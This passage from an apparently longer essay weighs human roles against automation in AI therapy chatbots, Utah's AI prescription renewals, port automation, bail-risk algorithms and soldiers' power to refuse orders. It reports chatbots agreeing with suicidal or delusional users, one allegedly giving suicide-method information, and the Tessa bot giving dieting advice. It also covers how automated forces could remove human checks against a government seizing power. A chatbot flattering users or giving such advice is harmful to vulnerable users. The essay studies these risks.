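Most people who turn to AI for support use general chatbots, which nobody designed or tested as therapists. OpenAI has estimated that 1.2 million people a week share suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. One of them was Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods that he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). OpenAI says it directs users who share suicidal thoughts to crisis lines and professionals.

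These chatbots tend to agree with people, which is dangerous for someone who is suicidal or delusional. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at Berkeley, blames a business model that rewards companies for keeping users engaged. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots and human therapists the same messages from imagined patients with delusions, suicidal thoughts and other symptoms. Therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, and the AI models less than 80%. Colorado legislators cited this study to support their law (EIN Presswire's *Law to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Goes into Effect*).

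Individual deaths can't show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. At that rate, about 70,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have talked to one shortly before. But the conversations are evidence about particular deaths. The companies hold them, and nobody outside can link them to what happened to the users.

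A chatbot can also do harm after passing a trial. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association decided to close its helpline, shortly after the helpline's staff had voted to unionise, and to offer a chatbot called Tessa instead. An earlier version of Tessa with scripted replies had done modestly better than a waiting list in a trial of 700 women, but the company that ran it had since added generative AI. Users reported that Tessa was giving them dieting advice, and the association took it offline before the helpline had closed. If the staff had blocked the switch to Tessa, they would have protected patients as well as their jobs.

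### Two patients

As with robotaxis and buses, whether a chatbot helps depends on what the patient would have had without it. Based on the Ukrainian trial, a woman with an anxiety score of 20 who already sees a therapist would see her score fall to 11 with therapy or 14 with the chatbot. Switching would leave her 3 points worse off but save her about $1,200 if she pays $150 for each of eight weekly sessions. American therapists commonly charge $100 to $200 a session without insurance.

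If a man with a depression score of 16 and no therapist improved as much as people in the Dartmouth trial, his score would fall to about 12 on the waiting list and about 8 with Therabot. Doctors usually treat 10 as the threshold for probable depression, so he could still be depressed after the waiting list but have only mild symptoms after using the chatbot.

A rule that covers both patients helps one and harms the other. The Therabot users with depression improved by about 51% and the waiting group by about 27%, a gain of 24 percentage points. Patients who leave a therapist lose about 15. If a fraction $f$ of users would otherwise have had a therapist, the chatbot reduces symptoms overall when

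$$(1-f) \times 24 > f \times 15,$$

which holds for $f$ below about 62%. If the waiting list doubled the apparent benefit, the limit would be 44%. This combines trials of different illnesses and leaves out rare but terrible harms, so it's only a rough guide.

Nobody knows $f$, but it is probably well below either limit. A US government survey found that about 61.5 million adults had a mental illness in 2024 and that nearly half got no treatment, although many may not have wanted any. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. A Colorado legislator said that about one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 use chatbots for mental health advice (Colorado Politics, *Colorado legislature pushes AI rules targeting health care, therapy and chatbots*, 2026).

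In Illinois, however, the man without a therapist can still open ChatGPT. The law makes him worse off if a purpose-built app is better than a general chatbot, but no large trial has compared them. Some therapy apps are probably general chatbots with a reassuring name. If most are, the law does him little harm and keeps him from thinking he is getting professional care. Therabot was still a research tool when the law passed, so people outside a trial couldn't have used it even without the ban.

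### Utah's prescription renewals

On 6 January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with the company Doctronic to let its AI renew prescriptions. State and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The programme covers about 190 common drugs, including birth control and drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new one, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and Doctronic left out all injectable drugs. The patient uploads an ID and a selfie and pays $4 (Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026)). Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients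 before it goes out. In the second phase they will sample 10% of cases, and in the third they will check cases at random.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported the results of the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and sent 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals. A second doctor approved most of the others, leaving about 2 that neither doctor accepted based on the information the AI had collected. Doctors thought about 9 of the 28 referrals were overly cautious.

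These figures are encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small. As of the spring, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, though it also had no robust evidence of benefit (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 250, or 1.2%, by the same reasoning applied to Waymo's deaths. And because a doctor approved each renewal, a clean record would be little evidence of how safe the AI is working alone.

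Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, says that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines properly, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its share of the deaths linked to that difficulty would be about 375 a year. Easier renewals couldn't prevent all of these, because Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford the drug. If AI renewals prevented a tenth of them, they would save nearly 40 lives a year in Utah, assuming Pavelle's figures are right. As with therapy, the benefit would go mainly to people who can't easily reach a doctor, since someone whose clinic renews a prescription the same day would save only a little time.

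The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the programme's immediate suspension in April and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the dose, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Busy clinics probably don't always do this, so the AI should have to match actual clinic practice. The state refused to suspend the programme because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That addresses the board's concern about the first phase but not about the later phases.

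Patients can still sue Doctronic, since the state waived only its own enforcement of professional rules. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, argued that the contract was unclear about the company's accountability for errors. She also warned that companies may change a tool after approval without the same scrutiny (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*), as happened with Tessa.

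The protests seem to have improved the programme. Utah set up a working group with the board, started an independent evaluation, clarified the terms on liability and dropped two drugs. In October it approved three more trials. One lets an app from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. The app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a visit to a dermatologist (HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026)). Nolla met the board first, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

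Nolla's AI must agree with doctors in at least 95% of cases before supervision is reduced, and it must never miss a patient who shouldn't get the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic's 91% agreement would fall short. But Utah says doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*), so for refills a 95% rule might require more agreement than doctors reach among themselves.

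### A ban or a licence for the tool

The Illinois law treats a chatbot that has done well in a randomised trial the same as an untested one. It protects patients from bad products now, but it will do more harm as good ones appear, because it makes no exception for tools shown to work. A licensing system would separate the two. The regulator could require a trial against ordinary care, staff to handle emergencies, reports of harm, and a new review whenever the company changes the model.

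Defenders of a ban reply that licensing is too slow. By November 2025, the FDA had not authorised any therapy product based on generative AI, and millions of people were already confiding in chatbots. Woebot's maker shut its app in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of FDA authorisation. If companies that run trials can't get authorisation, a state that waits for licences may leave its residents with only untested products.

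This is a good argument for banning unlicensed products in the meantime, but not for refusing licensed ones. California's vetoed bill would have prohibited AI from giving therapy directly unless the FDA had cleared it (Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026)). That seems better than the Illinois rule, although the exception would have had little effect until the FDA cleared a product. Even if a product is licensed, poorer patients in Colorado could miss out, since health plans there won't be allowed to pay for AI therapy.

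Neither approach addresses general chatbots, which were involved in the deaths that prompted these laws. Adam's Law, which Newsom signed three weeks before his veto, addresses the problem more directly. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to assess risks and, in certain cases, to notify parents when a child threatens self-harm. Such rules could apply to a situation like Adam Raine's. A ban on advertising therapy would probably not have changed his situation, because he was using a general-purpose product.

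Like radiologists, human therapists have a professional duty to their patients and can object when an employer cuts corners. A licence for software may not provide the same protection. In California the healthcare workers' union, which has its own interest in the outcome, complained to regulators that Kaiser Permanente, a large health provider, was using an automated questionnaire to decide what care patients needed, apparently without a clinician's review. Patients who filled it in couldn't tell whether anyone had read their answers. Kaiser says the tool doesn't use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions, and the state is investigating.

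## Dockworkers and automated cranes

Dockworkers have more leverage than therapists because they can close a port. On 1 October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), whose members work from Maine to Texas, went on strike at about three dozen East and Gulf Coast ports. Their employers belong to the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), a group of shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. The union called off the strike after three days, once the two sides had settled pay, but cargo had already backed up and shipping prices had risen. The two sides didn't agree on automation until January 2025, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract*.

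ILA members ratified the contract on 25 February 2025 with 99% in favour, according to Progressive Railroading's *Longshoremen ratify 6-year contract with USMX* (2025). The contract covers 24,000 container workers and raises the top base wage from $39 an hour to $63 by October 2029, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

### What the contract bans and allows

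The rules on equipment in USMX's *Master Contract* last until 30 September 2030.

| Equipment | Rule |
|---|---|
| Terminals and cargo equipment "devoid of human interaction" | Banned |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers off ships | Banned |
| Rail-mounted yard cranes already in use | May continue as they are |
| New yard cranes, which stack containers | Allowed with an ILA operator controlling the container's movement, and at least one operator per crane when the terminal is serving ships and trucks at once |
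| Other new technology | Allowed after agreement on staffing, or after arbitration |

The ban on full automation may forbid very little by itself, because a company could perhaps comply by having someone watch the machine. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found in 2021 that no fully automated container terminal existed anywhere. CBS News, using a looser definition, counts three in the United States, all in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

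The rule on yard cranes is stricter. A person must now control each container's movement, though they can do it from an office. Dennis Daggett, the ILA's executive vice president, had complained that employers called these cranes semi-automated although 95% of their work needed no operator. The union had won a ban on full automation in 2018, according to FreshFruitPortal's *ILA Executive VP defends union’s fight against automation* (2024), but the ban didn't stop the cranes.

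For other technology, an employer must negotiate with the local union for up to 120 days. If they can't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter, and it then goes to arbitration within another 30. The arbitrator must issue a binding decision within 30 days of the hearing. The union can therefore hold up a new system for about seven months plus the hearing, but it has no veto. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the ILA may stop work there.

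Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* concludes that the contract will keep out driverless trucks like those in Long Beach, but that employers have expanded semi-automation under similar clauses before. The union sued Virginia's port authority in August 2025 over automated yard cranes installed at a Norfolk terminal without consultation. The authority argued that its operating company, not the authority, was the employer. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026, mostly on technical grounds, and the union can file again (Chirls, *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*). It remains unclear whether a public port owner can install equipment that its operating company has promised to negotiate over.

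On the West Coast, Washington State went further in March 2026 by making permanent its ban on public funding for automated cargo equipment. The ban would otherwise have expired in 2031. Chirls reported in *This U.S. state just banned public funding for port automation* that the ban covers remotely operated machines even if a person can take control, so it closes the gap in the ILA's definition. Private companies can still buy the machines with their own money.

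### Whether automated terminals work better

These rules would clearly raise the cost of trade if automated terminals were much faster or cheaper than conventional ones, but the International Transport Forum found that automated ports are "generally not more productive". It counted 53 terminals with some automation, about 4% of world capacity. Size, location and organisation affected performance more than automation did, according to Hansa's *case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021).

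The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, interviewed 34 port authorities, terminal operators, equipment sellers, unions and others for *Port Infrastructure* (2024). Most said automation can increase capacity, but two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. The office also looked for published studies and performance data but didn't find enough to draw broad conclusions, so its report is mostly a collection of informed opinions.

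The consultancy McKinsey surveyed more than 40 port specialists in 2017 and found that automated terminals cost 15% to 35% less to run than conventional ones but were 7% to 15% less productive. McKinsey estimated that running costs would have to fall by about 25% to justify the investment, so automation was worthwhile at some terminals but not others.

People disagree partly because they measure different things. The two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach handled about 510 TEU per acre, compared with 350 at conventional terminals there. (A TEU is a twenty-foot container, half the length of a standard one.) That is a large advantage for a port with no room to expand, but a shipping line cares more about how long its ship is in port. Machines also perform poorly in situations their programmers didn't expect, and rain or fog can blind their sensors.

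One of the two terminals cost $1.4 billion and the other $700 million. Some operators told GAO that cargo equipment takes 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it may be worn out. According to The Loadstar's *The paradoxes of port productivity*, a manual terminal and an automated one cost about the same in total over 30 years.

One person GAO interviewed estimated that a terminal needs at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU a year to earn back the investment in automation, and most American ports handle less than that. If this is right, many East Coast terminals would not have automated fully even without the ILA's contract, so the contract adds no delay there under the cost-of-delay formula.

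Experts disagree about which ports suit automation. The Forum's researchers favoured gateway ports, where cargo arrives for the surrounding region in steady amounts, over ports that transfer containers between ships. Some of GAO's interviewees favoured transfer ports, because moving a container from ship to ship is simpler than sending it inland. S&P Global notes that a faster terminal may gain nothing if the warehouses are closed at night.

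The best argument for automation may be safety. One company told GAO that its terminal used to have two or three injuries a month, some of them fatal, and had had none in the months since it adopted automated yard cranes. At 2.5 a month, a six-year delay would lead to 180 injuries at that terminal. This is one company's account of a short period, and the Forum found little robust evidence that automation makes terminals safer overall. Much of the gain probably comes from getting people away from the cranes. The contract allows this in the yard, but operators of ship-to-shore cranes must still sit in the crane.

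### Two studies of jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach

The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents West Coast employers, commissioned Nacht and Henry's *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (2022), a study of what automation did to work at the two automated terminals. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), the West Coast dockworkers' union, paid for a study of the same question, Flaming and Burns's *Someone Else's Ocean* (2022).

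| | Nacht and Henry | Flaming and Burns |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for by | Employers | Union |
| What they measured | Paid hours at the automated terminals, 2015 to 2021 | Jobs that automation eliminated there, 2020 and 2021 |
| Result | Up 31.5%, compared with 13.9% at the other terminals | 572 full-time jobs lost a year |
| Why cargo grew there | Automation made the terminals more efficient | The terminals got bigger and took cargo from others |

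Both results could be correct. Nacht and Henry also report that the number of containers at the two terminals more than doubled. With exactly twice as many containers and 31.5% more hours, the work per container fell by

$$1 - \frac{1.315}{2} \approx 34\%.$$

Whether dockworkers as a group lost work depends on where the extra containers would otherwise have gone. If other terminals in the same two ports would have handled them by the old methods, dockworkers there lost more hours than the automated terminals added. Automation increased total work only if more than about two-thirds of the extra cargo would have gone to other ports. That seems unlikely, since imports surged during the pandemic and cargo rose across the two ports. However, the employers' count leaves out mechanics, and automation probably creates more work for them.

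On whether automation cost jobs, the union's figure of 572 is more plausible, but the loss is fairly small. Flaming and Burns estimate that moving cargo through the two ports takes 19.5 million hours of work a year, or about 9,750 full-time jobs, so the loss is about 6%. West Coast dockworkers had also agreed to automation in 2008 in return for better pay and benefits.

California commissioned another study, the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2024), whose panel included both the union and the employers. Both terminal operators and union representatives doubted that automation was as efficient as its promoters claim. Many preferred longer opening hours, better training and moving more containers by rail.

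### What the rules cost a shopper

The savings at stake are small for each item:

$$\text{saving per item} = \frac{\text{saving per container}}{\text{items per container}}$$

Dockworkers in Los Angeles and Long Beach earned about $1.2 billion in 2021 and moved 20 million twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU), which works out to $60 per TEU, or $120 per standard 40-foot container. Most containers go back empty, so an importer in effect pays for both trips, or $240. Benefits might add another 50%, for a total of $360. If automation cut the labour by 34%, it would save about $120 per container.

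| Goods | Assumed number per container | Saving per item |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of shoes | 8,000 | 1.5 cents |
| Televisions | 300 | 40 cents |
| Refrigerators | 100 | $1.20 |

This estimate ignores the cost of the machines, which might cancel the whole saving. It is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a shopper loses when a union blocks all automation.

Requiring one operator per yard crane costs much less. If an operator costs $81 an hour, a crane moves 20 containers an hour, and one person could otherwise supervise five cranes, the rule adds about $3.25 to each move. With four moves on a round trip, it adds $13 per container, or less than a fifth of a cent per pair of shoes. The monitor in a Minneapolis robotaxi would have added $9 to $24 to a single ride, because a car carries one or two passengers at a time, while a crane moves goods for thousands of people every hour.

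Los Angeles and Long Beach handle over 31% of the country's containerised cargo, according to Long Beach Post's *Strike vote by security workers threatens to halt most cargo*, which suggests that East and Gulf Coast ports move about 40 million TEU a year. A saving of $30 per TEU would be worth $1.2 billion a year. That is about $3.50 for each American, or $50,000 for each of the 24,000 workers under the ILA contract, which helps explain why dockworkers strike over automation and shoppers don't protest.

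Shoppers may not get the $3.50 anyway. An Australian union commissioned a report on the port operator DP World, which plans to use driverless trucks. The report found that the company's revenue from port charges had risen since 2019 while the workers' share had fallen from about half to a third, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* (2026). It predicts that DP World would charge the same after automating and keep the savings. The union has an interest in this conclusion, but it's reasonable where few terminals compete for the cargo.

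Truck drivers lose more from resistance to automation than shoppers do. Many are paid by the load, and *As L.A. ports automate, some workers are cheering on the robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reported that they could carry more loads from the automated terminals because they spent less time waiting. A full port could cost everyone even more. In 2021, as many as 100 ships waited off Los Angeles and Long Beach, and stacking containers closer together, as automated cranes can, would have helped.

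The ILA contract explicitly allows denser stacking. According to one appendix, operators with cameras and sensors can place containers two inches apart, but it gives no test results. *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), by the employers' group USMX, describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume with rail-mounted cranes while hours worked rose by the same proportion. If that is accurate, the cranes saved land rather than labour, so a rule that keeps operators on them gives up little of the benefit.

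### Whom the dockworkers' power serves

A small group of workers can stop a port. In November 2026, about 250 unarmed security guards at Los Angeles and Long Beach came within hours of striking. They make up about 2% of the ILWU's workforce there, but thousands of other dockworkers were expected to honor their picket line. The guards work at terminals that handle 85% of Long Beach's cargo and a third of Los Angeles's. They reached a tentative deal on the day their contract expired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal* (2026).

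According to the Los Angeles Times' *Port workers could strike as union fails to extend contract* (2026), the employers said they had offered to raise the guards' average earnings from more than $170,000 to $198,000. For 250 guards, the raise would cost about $7 million a year, far less than a shutdown, so the offer made sense for the employers whether or not the guards' work was worth that much.

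The best evidence that dockworkers' power serves only its holders includes their pay in Los Angeles and Long Beach, where they earn 83% more than people living nearby who don't work at the ports. UCLA researchers found that a premium remains after accounting for age, sex, ethnicity and education. More than 10,000 "casual" dockworkers at those ports have no union vote or medical benefits. If the guards had struck, truck drivers would have sat idle and warehouse workers could have lost hours. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* also describes long-standing concerns about hiring and payroll at the Port of New York and New Jersey. None of the automation rules in the ILA contract requires anything on behalf of customers or the public.

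Supporters of keeping dockworkers argue that the money saved by automation would go largely to foreign shipping companies, which own nine of the 11 terminal companies in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Flaming and Burns also estimate that dockworkers' spending supports about 7,000 other jobs in the area. The spending argument is weaker than it looks, because shoppers and truck drivers would also spend whatever automation saved them, and the same argument applies to any well-paid group.

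A better argument for keeping dockworkers is that people who can stop a port can refuse to help with something terrible. In 1984 San Francisco dockworkers refused for 11 days to unload cargo from apartheid South Africa. In 2008 dockworkers in Durban refused to unload Chinese weapons for Zimbabwe's government, which was attacking its opponents during an election. A court also blocked the shipment, and the ship left without unloading them. A port that needed only a few technicians would probably have unloaded the weapons unless the court acted in time.

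Both sides of the industry seem to agree that automation would take this power away. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* lists an end to labour disruptions among the benefits that early adopters had underestimated. Flaming and Burns say automation appeals to shipping companies mainly because they would not have to deal with the union.

Refusals like Durban's are rare, and most dock strikes are about pay and jobs. But a union that can't win a pay dispute probably couldn't protect members who refused to unload weapons either, so the public can't easily keep that power to refuse without putting up with ordinary strikes. At a few dollars per person a year, the price might be worth paying. That doesn't mean every dock job needs protecting, since 250 guards were enough to threaten two ports. However, a company can afford to buy a small group's cooperation.

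Dockworkers have often accepted money in place of work. In 1960, as containers began to replace loading by hand, a New York arbitration panel made shipping companies pay up to $1 for every ton that other workers had packed into containers, and they still pay it. The West Coast contract in force in 2022 guaranteed eligible members up to 40 hours' pay a week until retirement if automation or anything else left them short of work. This protects the income of current workers, but the employer doesn't have to replace them when they retire, and the union then has fewer members who can shut down the port.

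## Bail judges, police and soldiers

A judge's job includes refusing to keep someone in jail, whereas a dockworker who refuses to unload weapons risks her pay. Police officers and soldiers must obey lawful orders but may refuse unlawful ones. If any human roles have a lot of structural safety value, these do. Keeping humans in them may also have large drawbacks, which researchers have estimated for bail decisions.

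### The New York simulation

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge may also set cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit before going home. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court, which made the decision a prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested whether software would predict better than judges. They took the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, trained a program on some of the records and tested it on others.

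Judges often released people the program rated very risky. It predicted that 62.6% of the riskiest 1% would miss court if released. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56.3% of those they released did miss court.

Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues first used a method that needs outcomes only for released defendants. Which judge a defendant gets depends mostly on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. The researchers started with everyone the most lenient judges released, whose behavior was on record, and simulated jailing more of them, riskiest first, until the share in jail matched a stricter judge's. The stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient ones and had 18.7% less crime. Jailing people in order of predicted risk could have achieved the same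 reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points.

The headline result needed a stronger assumption, because it involves releasing people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. This assumption is too optimistic if judges had good reasons to jail them that the records don't show, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The results held up under fairly extreme assumptions about these reasons.

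On this basis, the program could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It would also have reduced the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. "Crime" in the New York results means missing a court date, though other offences, including violent ones, would have fallen too.

American local jails held over 750,000 people at the time, roughly two-thirds of them awaiting trial. On the most optimistic estimate, which assumes the result would have held everywhere, replacing human judgement would have meant about 210,000 fewer people in jail on any given day.

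The study simulated bail decisions from 2008 to 2013. In 2020 New York ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, so many of those decisions no longer arise. Kleinberg and colleagues expected judges to use the program as an aid and didn't propose letting it decide. The tools that courts have adopted are much simpler. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, found only one machine-learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

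### What happened when judges saw a score

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk from age and eight facts about criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, when tools of this kind compare a defendant who will offend with one who won't, they rate the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

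Two trials randomised whether the judge saw the score in each case, to test whether seeing it changes what judges do. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from Dane County, Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger trial in four Utah counties. The table combines the published counts.

| | Wisconsin | Utah |
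|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Score recommended bail or detention | 36% | 35% |
| Judge ordered it without seeing the score | 25.2% | 81.7% |
| Judge ordered it after seeing the score | 25.6% | 76.4% |

In Wisconsin, the score made little difference to the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it, and made about as many mistakes either way. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier report on the trial, found hints that the score made decisions milder for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. In the later analysis, the score didn't significantly improve decisions for any group. Following it automatically would have been worse, because it recommended bail for more people who would have caused no trouble.

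Utah's judges were much harsher than the score, and seeing it made them more lenient. They released 18.3% of defendants without bail when they hadn't seen the score and 23.6% when they had. Within two years, about 16.3% of the first group and 17.1% of the second faced a new charge or citation, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the increase was real, about one more person was charged or cited for every six more released without bail. Imai and colleagues conclude that whether the score helped depends on how bad one considers needless bail compared with crime.

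The score recommended bail about equally often in both places, so its effect depended on the judges.

Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to offend if released, but not how bail would change that likelihood. Suppose that two defendants each have a 40% chance of offending if released, and that bail would lower one's risk to 10% and leave the other's unchanged. They get the same score, though bail prevents crime only in the first case. Bail could even increase a third defendant's risk, perhaps because he loses his job while in jail.

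### When judges override the score

Judges who disagree with a score may have information the software lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that judges would not look worse just for being more lenient. Overriding the algorithm increased the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

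About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and considered mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk people after hearing about a different defendant's violent crime. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but otherwise had similar backgrounds.

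In the Wisconsin trial, the judge did better than the score alone, but the two studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the county's recommendation, which would have required bail more often than the judge did. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cut-off to match each judge. A score can rank defendants better than a judge and still lead to worse decisions if its cut-off is too strict. Whether the judge or the score is preferable also depends on values. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly preferable only if a needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date.

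In Virginia, judges changed their sentencing when they got a risk tool but later relied on it less, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). In Kentucky, where a law promoted the use of risk scores, rural judges responded more than other judges. Rural defendants had been about 8 percentage points more likely than others to wait in jail, and that gap closed and then reversed.

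The simulated gain has therefore not appeared in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. This doesn't refute the simulation, because no court has let a program like the simulated one decide who is released. But Ashesh Rambachan, who reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions, found a clear gain only from replacing judges' decisions where they make systematic mistakes. Whether replacing all their decisions was an improvement depended on how one weighs crime against jail.

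In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, letting judges override the algorithm led to about 24 more missed court dates or new arrests per 1,000 people released. This harm is real, but most of it is much less serious than a death on the road.

### Whether a judge who follows a score still checks anything

A judge's first decision after an arrest is partly a check on the police. In Utah, the judge reads the arresting officer's sworn statement, then decides both whether there was good reason for the arrest and what to do about bail. The risk score predicts what the defendant will do and doesn't assess whether the arrest was lawful. A judge can therefore follow the score on bail and still throw out a bad arrest, provided she reads the statement.

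Judges overrode scores in a quarter of cases in Wisconsin and about half in Utah, so they evidently don't follow them blindly. But scores may still affect how easily a judge can resist pressure. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. She thinks the recommendation protects judges from blame if the defendant later commits a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were more likely to follow advice to detain people. They returned to normal afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

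So a recommendation to release can make a judge more independent of angry voters, but a judge who rejects a recommendation to detain takes the blame alone. A government that controls the local formula could lower the cut-off for detention and so put pressure on every judge at once without giving any of them an order. This would be fairly easy to notice with the Public Safety Assessment, because it reports the facts behind each score and a defence lawyer can check them. A program like the New York one, which adds up many decision trees, would be harder to challenge.

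Angelova and colleagues suggest constraining the least skilled judges, and most judges would be more accurate if they always followed the algorithm. But banning overrides would also stop a judge from refusing to jail an opposition politician on a flimsy charge. The accuracy studies can't measure the value of that refusal, because they use routine arrests in a functioning democracy. Judges can follow the score in most cases and still check the government, as long as they are able to refuse and sometimes do.

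### Soldiers and police who refuse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that security forces limit what a government can do to its people in two ways. A government can't do too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both limits, and AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew.

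In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They planned to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance while a large crowd protected the building. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit, who expected many civilian deaths, refused to attack. The coup collapsed the next day. Some of the plotters had also lost their nerve, so the refusal was probably not the only cause.

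In the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942, the commander of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men, offered to excuse older men who didn't feel able to shoot the village's Jews. About a dozen stepped forward. The others rounded up and shot about 1,500 people. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to shoot avoided it or stopped partway. He argued that conformity and deference explained the killing better than fear of punishment.

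Józefów shows that the ability to refuse often protects nobody. A few refusals made no difference there because the remaining men could do the killing. In Moscow, the plotters needed a particular unit, and its officers could stop the attack. Suppose that a coup needs ten units and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

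If one program controls all ten units, the chance is at most 10%, and it is zero if the plotters control the program. Real units don't act independently, because soldiers watch what others do. That can also help, since other units may follow once one refuses.

### Oil-funded states

No state has yet replaced its taxpayers and soldiers with machines, so the nearest comparison is the oil-funded states that Kulveit and colleagues point to. Citizens there who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government, and the government can use its oil income to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

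Bahrain's government gets most of its revenue from oil and gas and recruited many of its police abroad. When mass protests began in 2011, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent about 1,500 troops and police, and the government crushed the protests. By contrast, Egypt's army, which relied on conscripts, announced that winter that it would not use force against protesters. Foreign police don't explain the whole difference, because Bahrain's rulers also belong to a religious minority.

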